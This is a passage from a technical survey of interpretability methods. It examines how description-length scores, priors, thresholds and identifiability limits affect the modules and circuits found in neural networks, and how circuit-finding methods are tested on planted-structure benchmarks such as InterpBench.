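s(2 − c)(log₂ k + 2α).

Ignoring the small change in k, the merged cost is lower when 2α(1 − c) < c log₂ k, which gives the rule in Bushnaq and colleagues:

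α < [c / (1 − c)] × ½ log₂ k.

With k = 10,000 and α = 10, the two pieces merge only if their overlap c exceeds about 0.60. This threshold rises with α, from 0.13 at α = 1 to 0.43 at α = 5 and 0.88 at α = 50. At α = 10, it falls from 0.67 for a dictionary of 1,000 groups to 0.50 for one of a million. As with modularity, whether two pieces merge depends partly on how much else the description covers.

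The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed uses about 205 of its 9,972 subcomponents at each position. Merging all 9,972 into one component gives a shorter description than leaving them separate if α is below about 0.28.

No value of α is obviously correct. If the score gave equal weight to a reader with the dictionary and a reader without it, α would be the number of bits in a rank-one matrix. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix at 8 bits per number, that is 30,720 bits, and two pieces would merge only if they coincided on more than 99.9% of their uses. Bushnaq and colleagues instead chose α by deciding how much overlap should justify a merge. They did not sweep it "particularly carefully", and they warn that their components may not be the best grouping. The number and size of the larger components therefore remain largely unsettled.

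### Choices before the score

Even when the score and its parameters are fixed, the result depends on how the experimenter prepares the data. In the 8-by-8 network, suppose one threshold on the weights leaves 13, 13, 1 and 1 edges in the four blocks. Under MDL, the split then shortens the description by 7.4 bits. If a lower threshold adds six weak weights to each of the sparse blocks, the counts become 13, 13, 7 and 7, and the split lengthens the description by 13.8 bits. Both graphs come from the same weights, and the score doesn't show which threshold better reflects what the network computes.

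The number of bits each extra parameter adds depends on its numerical precision. In the earlier coin example, stating a bias on a grid of 10,001 values took 13.3 bits, while a grid of 101 values takes 6.7. If a second bias shortened the rest of the message by 10 bits, including it would reduce the total length on the coarse grid but increase it on the fine one. The number of bits needed for a network's weights likewise depends on how much output error the user tolerates. If output error grows with the square of the rounding error, cutting the tolerated output error to a quarter adds one bit to every number in every component.

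The targeted decompositions of Vigouroux and Sharkey showed that the input distribution also matters, because it determines how often two subcomponents act together. Two subcomponents might act together on 80% of their uses in computer code but on 30% in ordinary prose. With k = 10,000 and α = 10, they would merge in a study of code and stay separate in a study of prose. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* seeks components that are few in number on the network's training distribution, which is a sensible default but may not cover the inputs that matter later. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a two-layer model trained on simple stories and found cleaner components, though they acknowledge that the range of text is much narrower.

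The importance cut-off determines what counts as a use. VPD's clustering counts a subcomponent as in use if its importance is above 0.01, while the procedure that collects examples for labelling subcomponents uses 0.1. Suppose two subcomponents are each strongly important at 100 positions, 20 of them shared. At 60 of the 80 positions where only the first is strongly important, the second has an importance of 0.05, and vice versa. With a cut-off of 0.1, the overlap is 20%, and the clustering keeps them separate at α = 10. With a cut-off of 0.01, each has 160 uses, 140 of them shared, so the overlap is 88% and the clustering merges them. Bushnaq and colleagues report many very small importances that they do not consider meaningful, and say that these make it hard to choose a cut-off.

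### Two description lengths for the same networks

Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026) compared two description lengths in *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, a study of networks whose units communicate through discrete pulses. They divided recurrent networks into fixed communities, including one for each possible action, and trained them on control tasks. They scored the communities with the map equation, which gives the average number of bits per step needed to describe a random walk on a graph. The code uses short local names inside a community and an extra codeword whenever the walk moves to another, so a walk that rarely leaves its community has a short description.

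The walk can be based on the weights, so that the next step is more likely to follow a stronger connection. It can also be based on recorded activity, where a step from one neuron to another means that the second fired shortly after the first. Ramavarapu and colleagues calculated the description length both ways for 140 trained networks per task, with different amounts of wiring between communities. The rank correlation between the two lengths was +0.78 on CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. On LunarLander, a task of landing a spacecraft, it was −0.24, so networks that looked more compressible from their weights tended to look slightly less compressible from their activity.

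The disagreement also appeared on Acrobot, a task that requires swinging up a two-part pendulum. In a separate comparison of 60 networks per task, the correlation was close to zero on both Acrobot and LunarLander but +0.71 on CartPole.

The researchers found that training changed the wiring in opposite ways on the two tasks. When their learning rule included no pressure towards modularity, CartPole networks lost nearly all their connections between communities. In LunarLander networks, the average weight between communities roughly tripled, and the share of weight inside communities fell from 77% to 31%. The researchers do not yet know why. Part of the mismatch may also come from the activity measure, which counts every spike that follows another within a short window. The researchers say most of these pairs are coincidences rather than effects of a connection.

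This is strong evidence that a code for weights cannot substitute for a code for activity. It is weaker evidence about finding modules, because the communities were fixed in advance rather than chosen to minimize either description length.

### Comparing and testing priors

This sensitivity isn't a good reason to prefer clustering methods that don't require a stated prior, because Peixoto and Kirkley show that those methods have implicit priors. Modularity, for example, implies a two-peaked prior on the number of groups, and Infomap, the standard clustering method based on the map equation, typically implies a similar one. Few users would choose such a prior if they had to write it down. When a prior is explicit, others can at least object to it, replace it and measure the difference in bits.

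Description lengths also let us compare codes or average over them. If the one-bit-per-unit code and the equal-halves code are equally credible for the 12, 12, 2, 2 network, averaging the probabilities gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the split. Peixoto uses odds of 2 as an example of evidence too weak to reject the alternative. Reporting weak evidence for the split is more accurate than firmly accepting it based on one code or firmly rejecting it based on the other.

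Hierarchical priors apply the same idea to parameters that a user would otherwise fix. The nested block model does this for the table of edge counts. For BDeu, giving α the values 1, 2, 4 and 8 with equal probability yields odds of about 1.4 to 1 for the edge between the two units that match on 60 inputs. *Robust learning Bayesian networks for prior belief* (2012) instead approximates the BDeu score and removes the terms that make it sensitive to α. A hierarchy still needs a prior at the top, but that prior usually has less influence.

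A sweep repeats the analysis over a range of settings to show which groups persist. For VPD this should take fairly little compute, because α and the importance cut-off come into the clustering step, after the compute-intensive training. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest going further and predicting a range of cut-offs for each subcomponent, so that one decomposition could give both short, rough descriptions and longer, more accurate ones.

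But a sweep does not guarantee that any setting is right. Modularity's resolution parameter controls the typical size of the groups, and *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) found that on realistic test graphs, often no value recovered the planted partition. A value that keeps small groups separate can split large ones. With Peixoto and Kirkley's conversion to description length, researchers can choose such parameters without relying on how plausible the groups look.

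Researchers can also report a posterior over partitions instead of only the best one. The Monte Carlo search for block models already visits partitions in proportion to their posterior probability, so collecting the samples takes little extra computation. Peixoto does this for a network of friendships in a karate club that later split in two. The shortest description puts everyone in one group, but partitions with more than one group hold about half of the posterior probability. Some of these separate the leaders and their close allies from everyone else, while others match the factions of the later split.

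A posterior over partitions depends on the prior. Sampling partitions at a single setting of the prior shows which groups are uncertain under that setting, but not whether another reasonable setting would favour different groups. To check this, researchers would need to sample under several priors or include the choice of prior in the sampling.

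## When several structures fit equally well

Even when the data, the code and its settings are fixed, two different structures can have equal or nearly equal description lengths. A structure is identifiable if the data and the stated criteria single it out, up to relabelling such as swapping the names of two groups. Identifiability can fail because different weights compute the same function, because the data contain too little information, or because different structures make the same predictions about the data. It can also fail because the network itself contains several parts that can do the same job.

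### Rescaling and rotation

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Any positive factor c works, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), so a hidden layer with 256 ReLU units has 256 scale factors that can each be chosen freely.

Rescaling a ReLU unit can change the thresholded graph. In the network with two layers of 8 units whose four blocks hold 13, 13, 1 and 1 edges, splitting the layers into groups saves 7.4 bits. Suppose the second layer is a hidden ReLU layer, the weights that count as edges are all 0.5, the others are 0.05, and the threshold is 0.2. If a second-layer unit has three edges from its own group and none from the other, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 raises its weak incoming weights to 0.5, so all eight now count as edges. The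 blocks then hold 14, 13, 5 and 1 edges, and the split saves only 2.2 bits. After the same change to a similar unit in the other group, the blocks hold 14, 14, 5 and 5, and the split makes the description 5.3 bits longer. MDL would find modules in the original network and none in the rescaled one, although both give the same output for every input.

A simple remedy is to work from the input forward before thresholding, rescaling each hidden unit so that the squares of its incoming weights add up to 1 and adjusting its outgoing weights to match. All the rescaled versions of the network then have the same graph. Training with an L2 penalty also makes extreme cases unlikely, because the penalty is lowest when each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are about equal in total size. Correlations between activations don't have this problem, since multiplying an activation by 10 leaves its correlations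 unchanged. Parameter components can be rescaled along with the network, and ablating them then has exactly the same effects as before.

When no nonlinearity separates two weight matrices, many different pairs of matrices compute the same function, because the product W₂W₁ equals (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁) for any invertible matrix R, including any rotation. Suppose input a passes through one linear unit to the first output, and input b passes through another to the second. The graph consists of two separate chains and has a modularity Q of 0.5. Rotating the middle layer by 45 degrees leaves the outputs as a and b, but it gives all eight weights an absolute value of 0.71, and no partition of the new graph has a Q above 0. A ReLU layer doesn't generally allow such rotations, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately.

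An attention head's internal coordinates can be rotated without changing its output. The head compares a query vector with a key vector through their dot product, which stays the same if both vectors rotate together. Its value and output matrices multiply each other directly, so a rotation of one can be undone in the other. Some models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which limits the other rotations that can be applied to those two. The individual coordinates inside a head are still generally arbitrary, so a graph of heads should use whole heads as nodes.

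### Groups that leave too little evidence

A graph can also contain real groups that no method can recover. Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2013), in *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks*, studied random graphs with N nodes in q equal groups. Two nodes share an edge with probability c_in/N if they are in the same group and c_out/N if they are not. The graphs are sparse, meaning that the average degree c stays fixed as N grows. Every group also has the same average degree, so degrees provide no clue. In large graphs of this kind, efficient methods can recover the groups better than chance if

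|c_in − c_out| > q√c.

With two groups and an average degree of 8, the groups can be detected only if c_in and c_out differ by more than 2√8, or about 5.66. Since the two parameters average 8, c_in must be above 10.83 and c_out below 5.17. A node then has, on average, more than 5.41 neighbours in its own group and fewer than 2.59 in the other. If the averages are five and three instead, no method can identify the groups better than guessing, even though they exist.

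The threshold comes from how quickly information fades along edges. Nodes d steps away carry some evidence about a node's group, but each step weakens it by a factor of

λ = (c_in − c_out) / qc.

About c^d nodes lie at distance d, so the variance of their combined influence is proportional to (cλ²)^d. If each node has five neighbours inside its group and three outside, λ is 1/4 and cλ² is 1/2, so the variance halves with every step. Above the threshold cλ² = 1, the variance grows with every step instead, and the groups become detectable.

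Decelle and colleagues also estimate how many assignments have the same group sizes and edge counts as the planted one, and so fit equally well. For 1,000 nodes, each with five neighbours inside its group and three outside, their formula gives about 2^818. The graph as a whole looks like a random graph without groups, so a block-model score should be best when every node is in one group. This answer is unique and summarizes the evidence fairly, but it is wrong about how the graph was made.

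They derived these results with methods from statistical physics, and mathematicians later proved the threshold for two groups. With more groups, there can be a range in which the graph contains enough information to detect the groups but no known fast algorithm can find them. In a common benchmark with four groups and an average degree of 16, researchers had expected to detect the groups once nodes averaged more than 4 neighbours in their own group, but the threshold for efficient algorithms is 7.

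Modules are easier to detect in denser graphs. In a graph with 1,000 nodes, two groups and an average degree of 100, the groups are detectable when the edge probability is just above 11% inside them and just below 9% between them. At an average degree of 8, the probability inside groups has to be more than twice the probability between them. Heavy pruning could therefore hide modules that were detectable before. The exact numbers don't apply to trained networks, whose graphs have layers, weights and uneven degrees, all of which can provide extra evidence.

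### Graphs that predict the same data

With dependency graphs, even unlimited data may not be enough. Suppose the activations of three units satisfy X → Y → Z, so that X affects Z only through Y. The joint probability can be written in three ways:

P(x)P(y|x)P(z|y) = P(y)P(x|y)P(z|y) = P(z)P(y|z)P(x|y).

In the graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z, units X and Z are independent once Y is known. Graphs that imply the same independences, as these three do, are called Markov equivalent. If the units are on or off, each graph also has five free probabilities, so BIC gives all three the same score on any dataset.

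The graph X → Y ← Z is different because it makes X and Z independent until Y is known, after which they are usually dependent. It has six free probabilities. In general, two graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of nodes and have the same colliders, which are places where arrows from two unconnected nodes meet. The 25 directed graphs without loops on three variables fall into 11 equivalence classes.

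Trained networks provide information that most datasets lack. Signals in a feedforward network only move forward, which rules out arrows from later layers to earlier ones. Researchers can also set a unit by hand and see which others change. Clustering scores have a similar ambiguity in the earlier ring of four hidden units, where grouping by input and grouping by output give the same Q. Layer order doesn't help there, since both groupings are consistent with it.

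### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested identifiability on networks so small that they could try every candidate. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit on its own, with all other units and connections removed, and 85 circuits made no errors.

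They then interpreted each circuit by dividing every unit's activations into high and low values and finding a logic gate that matched the division. On average, a circuit had 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543. They also started from an algorithm and looked for units that carry its intermediate values. They tested each match by activation patching, checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms they tried matched perfectly, with a combined 159 possible placements in the network.

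As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, which suggests that spare capacity was partly responsible for how large they were. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

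The explanations disagree less than these counts suggest. If a circuit works and five other connections make no difference to it, each can be included or left out, which gives 32 valid circuits with the same mechanism. Some of the algorithms are also more similar than they look. In a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found that 4 of 56 candidate formulas matched perfectly. One computes "not both, and at least one", and another computes "not (both or neither)". Both are placed on the same units with the high and low values swapped, so they are two ways of writing the same computation.

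Real ambiguity remains after these allowances. In that second network, either of two units in the first hidden layer could be the one that computes "at least one", and the test gave no reason to choose between them.

### Different circuits, same behaviour

Larger models have too many circuits to enumerate, so researchers compare the ones a search returns. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy the token that had followed the same five-token sequence earlier in the prompt. The researchers drew the tokens from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rarer to more common words, or from a mixture. They ran each extraction three times, with new data each time.

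The table shows how much the circuits overlapped, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit. For the last two columns, the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions, added the edges found only in one, and measured the gain in accuracy.

| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions |
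|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Edges that seemed specific to one frequency band helped almost as much on the others. Repeated extractions also varied widely. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band, yet each circuit did about as well on the other extractions' test data as on its own. Swapping the model's internal activations across bands had almost the same effect as swapping them within a band.

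A control makes these results more convincing by showing that the procedure can detect different mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorised table, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed that six of them used different parts for the two rules. In those six, the procedure found circuits with an overlap of only 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

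Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero, so the rest of the network did not contain a working substitute. The results therefore don't establish that the Pythia models contain several complete copying mechanisms. The circuits probably share essential parts and differ in edges that can replace one another or that the search kept by chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that telling these possibilities apart would require ablating several circuits together.

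### Several ways to change an answer

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) changed models' answers to questions by copying in neuron activations from simpler questions. For example, the correct answer to who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* is Scar, but a model can be made to answer Simba by copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a question about who the main character is. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each of up to 11 such questions in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

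| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | Of these, questions where two non-overlapping subsets each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

Random groups of 12 neurons never changed the answer. Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of 15 questions where the correct answer led by less than 4 logits (the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities), but for only 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

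This pattern can arise without duplicate neurons. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the correct answer's lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons can reverse it, so two separate groups of five can each do so. If the lead is 4, reversing it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. The measured effects were roughly additive, so much of the non-uniqueness may come from counting only whether the answer changes.

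The groups also mainly affected the questions for which Yavuz had selected them. Rephrasing a question barely changed how their subsets ranked by effect, but the full groups had only about 5–12% as much effect on other questions. Two subsets can therefore be interchangeable for one answer without being interchangeable in general.

### Are the circuits interchangeable?

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes the idea that different circuits are versions of one mechanism. Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, varying seven choices an analyst has to make, including the search objective, the ablation method and the performance metric. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 returned a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges.

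Mahale used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement of its size and main layers, of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Pairs of circuits gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, given by 41% of circuits, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, given by 28%, attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. When Mahale compared only the main layers of circuits of the same size, the statements still differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits.

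Mahale compared the circuits' behavior by checking whether they answered the same prompts correctly. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but about 59.7% agreement would be expected from their accuracies alone. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

That conclusion is right for the whole collection, but many of these circuits hardly perform the task. A third of them have 10 of the model's 32,491 edges, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing between the two names. More than half of the combinations that returned a circuit used comprehensiveness as the metric. Comprehensiveness measures how much removing a circuit harms performance, so a circuit can score well without being able to do the task alone.

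A low kappa also doesn't show that two accurate circuits compute their answers differently. If two circuits follow the same rule, are each right on 95% of prompts and make their errors independently, they agree on 90.5% of prompts but have a kappa of zero.

The studies are compatible given this difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues held the search method fixed, compared circuits that kept most of the model's accuracy, and found them largely interchangeable. Mahale shows that reasonable analysts using other settings can obtain circuits that are not interchangeable. Neither study shows how often accurate circuits from very different search methods share a mechanism, and each covers only one or two tasks.

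### Does the shortest description break the tie?

Preferring the shortest description removes some alternatives. If a circuit works without a certain edge, leaving it out saves bits, so the 32 variants in the earlier example reduce to one. This preference can't decide between exact duplicates, because naming one of two interchangeable units takes as many bits as naming the other. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether a completely different explanation should be rejected just because it uses one more unit.

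If two circuits reproduce the model equally well but one has an extra edge, a description length score strongly favours the smaller one. Naming an extra edge among the 32,491 in GPT-2 small takes about 15 bits, which makes the smaller circuit about 32,000 times as probable. This preference comes entirely from the prior, since the network's behaviour doesn't favour either circuit.

Changing the code can reverse which circuit has the shorter description. Suppose one circuit has five edges into a single component, and another has four edges into four different components. At 15 bits per edge, they take 75 and 60 bits. A second code could list each receiving component once, using 7.3 bits to identify it among 156, and then list its incoming edges at about 7.7 bits each. The circuit with five edges then takes 46 bits, while the other still takes 60.

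The best-scoring partition can also be improbable when many others score nearly as well. Suppose its description is 5 bits shorter than each of 1,000 alternatives, which makes it 32 times as probable as any one of them. Together, the alternatives are still about 31 times as probable as the best partition, so its probability is only about 3%. And as the lookup table showed, even a very short description can be useless as an account of the network.

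### Agreement between training runs

Methods that learn their parts can give different results when run with different random seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this for VPD by matching each subcomponent in one run with the most similar one in another and averaging the cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Objects compared | Average best match |
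|---|---|
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 |
| VPD whole rank-one pieces before training | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Transcoders trained on the network's final output | 0.44 |

Whole VPD pieces from different runs have low cosine similarity partly because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines between their read directions and between their write directions. If both of those are 0.5, the overall cosine is only 0.25. The runs clearly find something in common, but they don't converge on one set of pieces.

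These figures don't show whether the runs differ because the search failed or because several answers score almost equally well. Comparing the runs' losses would help. If one run had a clearly lower loss, the others would have stopped short of the best answer. If all the runs had about the same loss despite finding different pieces, VPD's criteria would permit several answers.

Consistency across seeds also does not show that a decomposition is faithful. The transcoders trained on each layer's output agreed best across seeds, but at comparable sparsity they reproduced the network's predictions less accurately than VPD did. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest there may be a space of equally good decompositions, and regard agreement between seeds as desirable but less important than mechanistic faithfulness.

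### Reporting more than one structure

A unique explanation may not be necessary. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful if it lets someone predict or control a network's behaviour, even if other explanations do so equally well. They compare such explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the same motion in different terms.

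Sometimes a set of equivalent answers has a compact description. Users of Bayesian networks can draw an edge without an arrowhead wherever its direction differs between equivalent graphs. For rescaled networks, researchers can report one normalised version. For circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their experiments.

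A posterior is more informative when the partitions are not equally probable. Decelle and colleagues explain that assigning each node to its most probable group gets more nodes right on average than choosing the most probable partition. But group names are arbitrary, so averaging over all two-group partitions would give every node a 50% chance of being in each group. The probability that two nodes belong to the same group doesn't depend on the names, so it can be averaged without this problem.

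Such averages can still hide important relationships between units. If either of two duplicate units is enough for a behaviour, a posterior over minimal circuits may give each unit a probability of one half. The probabilities could be the same if only one of the units can produce the behaviour and it is uncertain which. An experimenter would need to remove the units separately and then together to distinguish these cases.

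Whether a set of answers is adequate depends on its use. Any one answer may be enough to predict what a network will do, but an engineer who wants to remove a capability needs to know about every part that could supply it. Mahale proposes accepting a statement in a regulatory filing only if a large enough share of reasonable analyses produces it. The most common statement in the GPT-2 study reached 41%, well below the loosest proposed requirement of 80%.

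## Tests on networks with planted structure

Nobody can say for certain whether a proposed set of modules is right for an ordinary trained network, so researchers also test their methods on networks with planted structure, where they have built in the modules or circuits themselves. Builders are usually less certain about a test network's structure the more it resembles an ordinary network.

### Ways to plant an answer

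| Test network | What its builder knows | Resemblance to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph with assigned groups | The group of every node | None, since the graph computes nothing |
| Hand-built weights | The job of every weight | Same kind of network, but no training |
| Program compiled into a transformer | The algorithm and the components that carry it out | Same kind of network, but no training and mostly zero weights |
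| Transformer trained to match a known circuit | Which components affect the output in the training tests | Gradient descent, with extra training objectives |
| Toy task | The task, but not how the network performs it | Ordinary training on a very small scale |

With a random graph, the experimenter assigns every node to a group before drawing any edges, so the correct groups are known. The test can still be unfair, because no method can recover groups below the detectability threshold.

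*Interpretability in Parameter Space* tests APD on a network with hand-built weights. The network has two hidden layers and outputs the sum of whichever of four curves are switched on. Each curve has its own on-off input and its own ten neurons, so the correct decomposition has four components. The paper reports four components that each mostly contain the weights for one curve. Some also have weights where the original network has none, and some of the output weights are in the wrong component. The researchers say they cherry-picked this result from many runs, and small changes to the settings gave very different results. They suspect hand-written weights are harder for APD than trained ones, so a failure on this test would also be difficult to interpret.

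Tracr compiles programs in RASP, a small language of operations that transformers can perform, into transformer weights, so nobody has to write the weights by hand. The resulting transformer is certain to run the program. However, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most of its weights and activations are zero and that it has no superposition. A method could do well on such a network just by ignoring everything that is zero.

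### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues use Tracr's output as a template for training more realistic transformers. They assign each component of the compiled circuit to a component of a new transformer. During training, they run both networks on one input, replace the activations of corresponding components with their values on another input, and penalise the new transformer if its output differs from the template's.

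An earlier version of this procedure replaced the values of only the assigned components, so it could miss unassigned components that affect the output. For example, a network might be meant to compute 3x + 2 using only component A. If A outputs 3x + 2, B outputs x and C outputs −x, the total is correct, and it also changes correctly when A's value is taken from another input. But replacing B's value alone changes the output too, which should not happen if only A is used. The stricter procedure in *INTERPBENCH* also replaces the values of unassigned components and penalises any change in the output.

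The training penalty can still miss components whose outputs are constant. If B always outputs 5 and C always outputs −5, replacing either value with one from another input changes nothing, but setting B to zero lowers the output by 5. This could explain why Gupta and colleagues saw an effect when they set the activations of components outside the planted circuits to zero, but not when they replaced them with averages. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many people consider zero ablation unreliable. The penalty also replaces only one unassigned component at a time, so it doesn't directly rule out components that matter only in combination.

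The benchmark contains 86 transformers, of which 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the published circuit for identifying indirect objects. Gupta and colleagues trained the main 16 until every replacement gave the correct output on held-out inputs. In the layer they examined, the weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained transformer, and ACDC's results on these models were closer to its results on ordinary models than its results on Tracr's models were. But each transformer runs only one small algorithm, and training pushes everything outside the circuit to have no effect. Ordinary training doesn't do this, so ordinary circuits are probably messier.

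Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that this kind of planting often fails. They applied the training procedure to 30 more programs and checked whether each trained transformer still behaved like its program on new inputs. Of these, 21 failed and one did not compile in time. They added the other eight to the benchmark. If harder programs fail more often, the networks that pass will make circuit-finding look easier than it is.

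They also found that the original benchmark contains fewer separate tests than its size suggests. One model was defective, and 48 others had the same circuits as eight of the models they kept. Anyone who treats all 86 results as independent will therefore be far too confident when comparing methods.

### Circuit-finding scores

The usual score for these tests is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge of the true circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

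In 2024, Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their 16 main models. ACDC clearly outperformed node-wise Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components a network can do without. In an earlier comparison, based on circuits identified by hand, the two had performed about equally. Edge attribution patching (EAP) did poorly, but its variant EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. The models had very small gradients, possibly because of how they were trained, and this may have put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

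Tan and colleagues reran these methods on 16 test cases, 15 from the original benchmark and one of their own. They also added two methods from graph learning. The first, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), trains a neural network on 25 other transformers with known circuits and then predicts the circuit of a new one. The second adapts PGExplainer, a tool for explaining the predictions of graph neural networks.

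In the table, precision is the share of selected edges that belong to the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true circuit that the method selected. Both use circuits no larger than the true one. The last column measures how much the selected circuits' behaviour differs from the full model's, averaged over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better. It gives means, while the other columns give medians.

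| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Behaviour gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.168 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 | 0.179 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.105 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork Probing, nodes | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.138 |

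The AUROC figures for GCL come from a different version of the method than its other figures. The ranking also depends on how the AUROC is calculated. The AUROC figures here use every possible cut-off where a method allows it. With ten fixed circuit sizes instead, EAP-IG ranks first, followed by PGExplainer at 0.950 and GCL at 0.946.

A method can score a high AUROC and still pick out a poor circuit, because true circuits are small. Suppose a network has 262 edges, 15 of them in the circuit, and a method ranks 15 wrong edges first and the 15 correct ones immediately after. The correct edges still rank above the other 232 wrong ones, so the AUROC is 232/247, or 0.94, but the top 15 edges include none of the circuit.

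The table also shows that a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the planted one. Edge-wise Subnetwork Probing has almost as small a behaviour gap as ACDC, but typically half of its edges are wrong. EAP recovers slightly more of the true circuit than ACDC, but its behaviour gap is about four times as large. On an ordinary network, we can measure only the behaviour gap, and these results suggest that it is a poor substitute for knowing the true circuit.

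### Features in superposition

Researchers have tested parameter decomposition mainly on toy tasks, where they train a small network normally and argue from the task what its mechanisms must be. One network squeezes its inputs through a narrow layer and then reconstructs them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The network maps five inputs to a layer of two dimensions, and each column of W is the direction that represents one input. Most inputs are zero most of the time, and a column affects the layer only when its input is nonzero, so the five columns are the presumed mechanisms. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, could not find them because it divides a matrix with two rows into at most two pieces.

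To measure recovery, the researchers find, for each column, the component that best matches its direction. They report the average cosine similarity and the average length of the matching component relative to the original column. The table compares the results for APD with those that Bushnaq and colleagues report for its successor, SPD.

| Network | APD similarity | APD length | SPD similarity | SPD length |
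|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD found the right directions, but its components were 7–11% too short. In the five-feature network the components still add up to W, so the missing part of each column must be in other components. One likely cause of the shrinkage is APD's simplicity loss, which rewards smaller weights. SPD has no such loss and shows almost no shrinkage. APD succeeded on the five-feature test only after an adjustment that didn't help on other networks.

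The similarity and length scores alone would not reveal a complete failure to decompose. If a method returned the whole matrix W as a single component, that component would match every column perfectly, and both scores would be 1. The published plots show that APD did separate the columns, and each of SPD's rank-one pieces can match two columns only if they lie along the same line. A better measure would match components to columns one to one and count anything left over as an error.

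Bushnaq and colleagues made the test harder by inserting an identity matrix, which passes the middle layer's activations on unchanged. Every input uses the whole matrix, so it serves as a small negative control, where the correct result is to find no separate parts. A dictionary of activations could keep dividing such a layer into more specialised directions. In the five-feature network, SPD had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix but used only five for W and two for the identity matrix, the minimum for a matrix of rank two. Those two subcomponents always act together, so they count as one component.

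### A hundred functions in fifty neurons

A second toy task, called compressed computation, has 100 inputs and asks for

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

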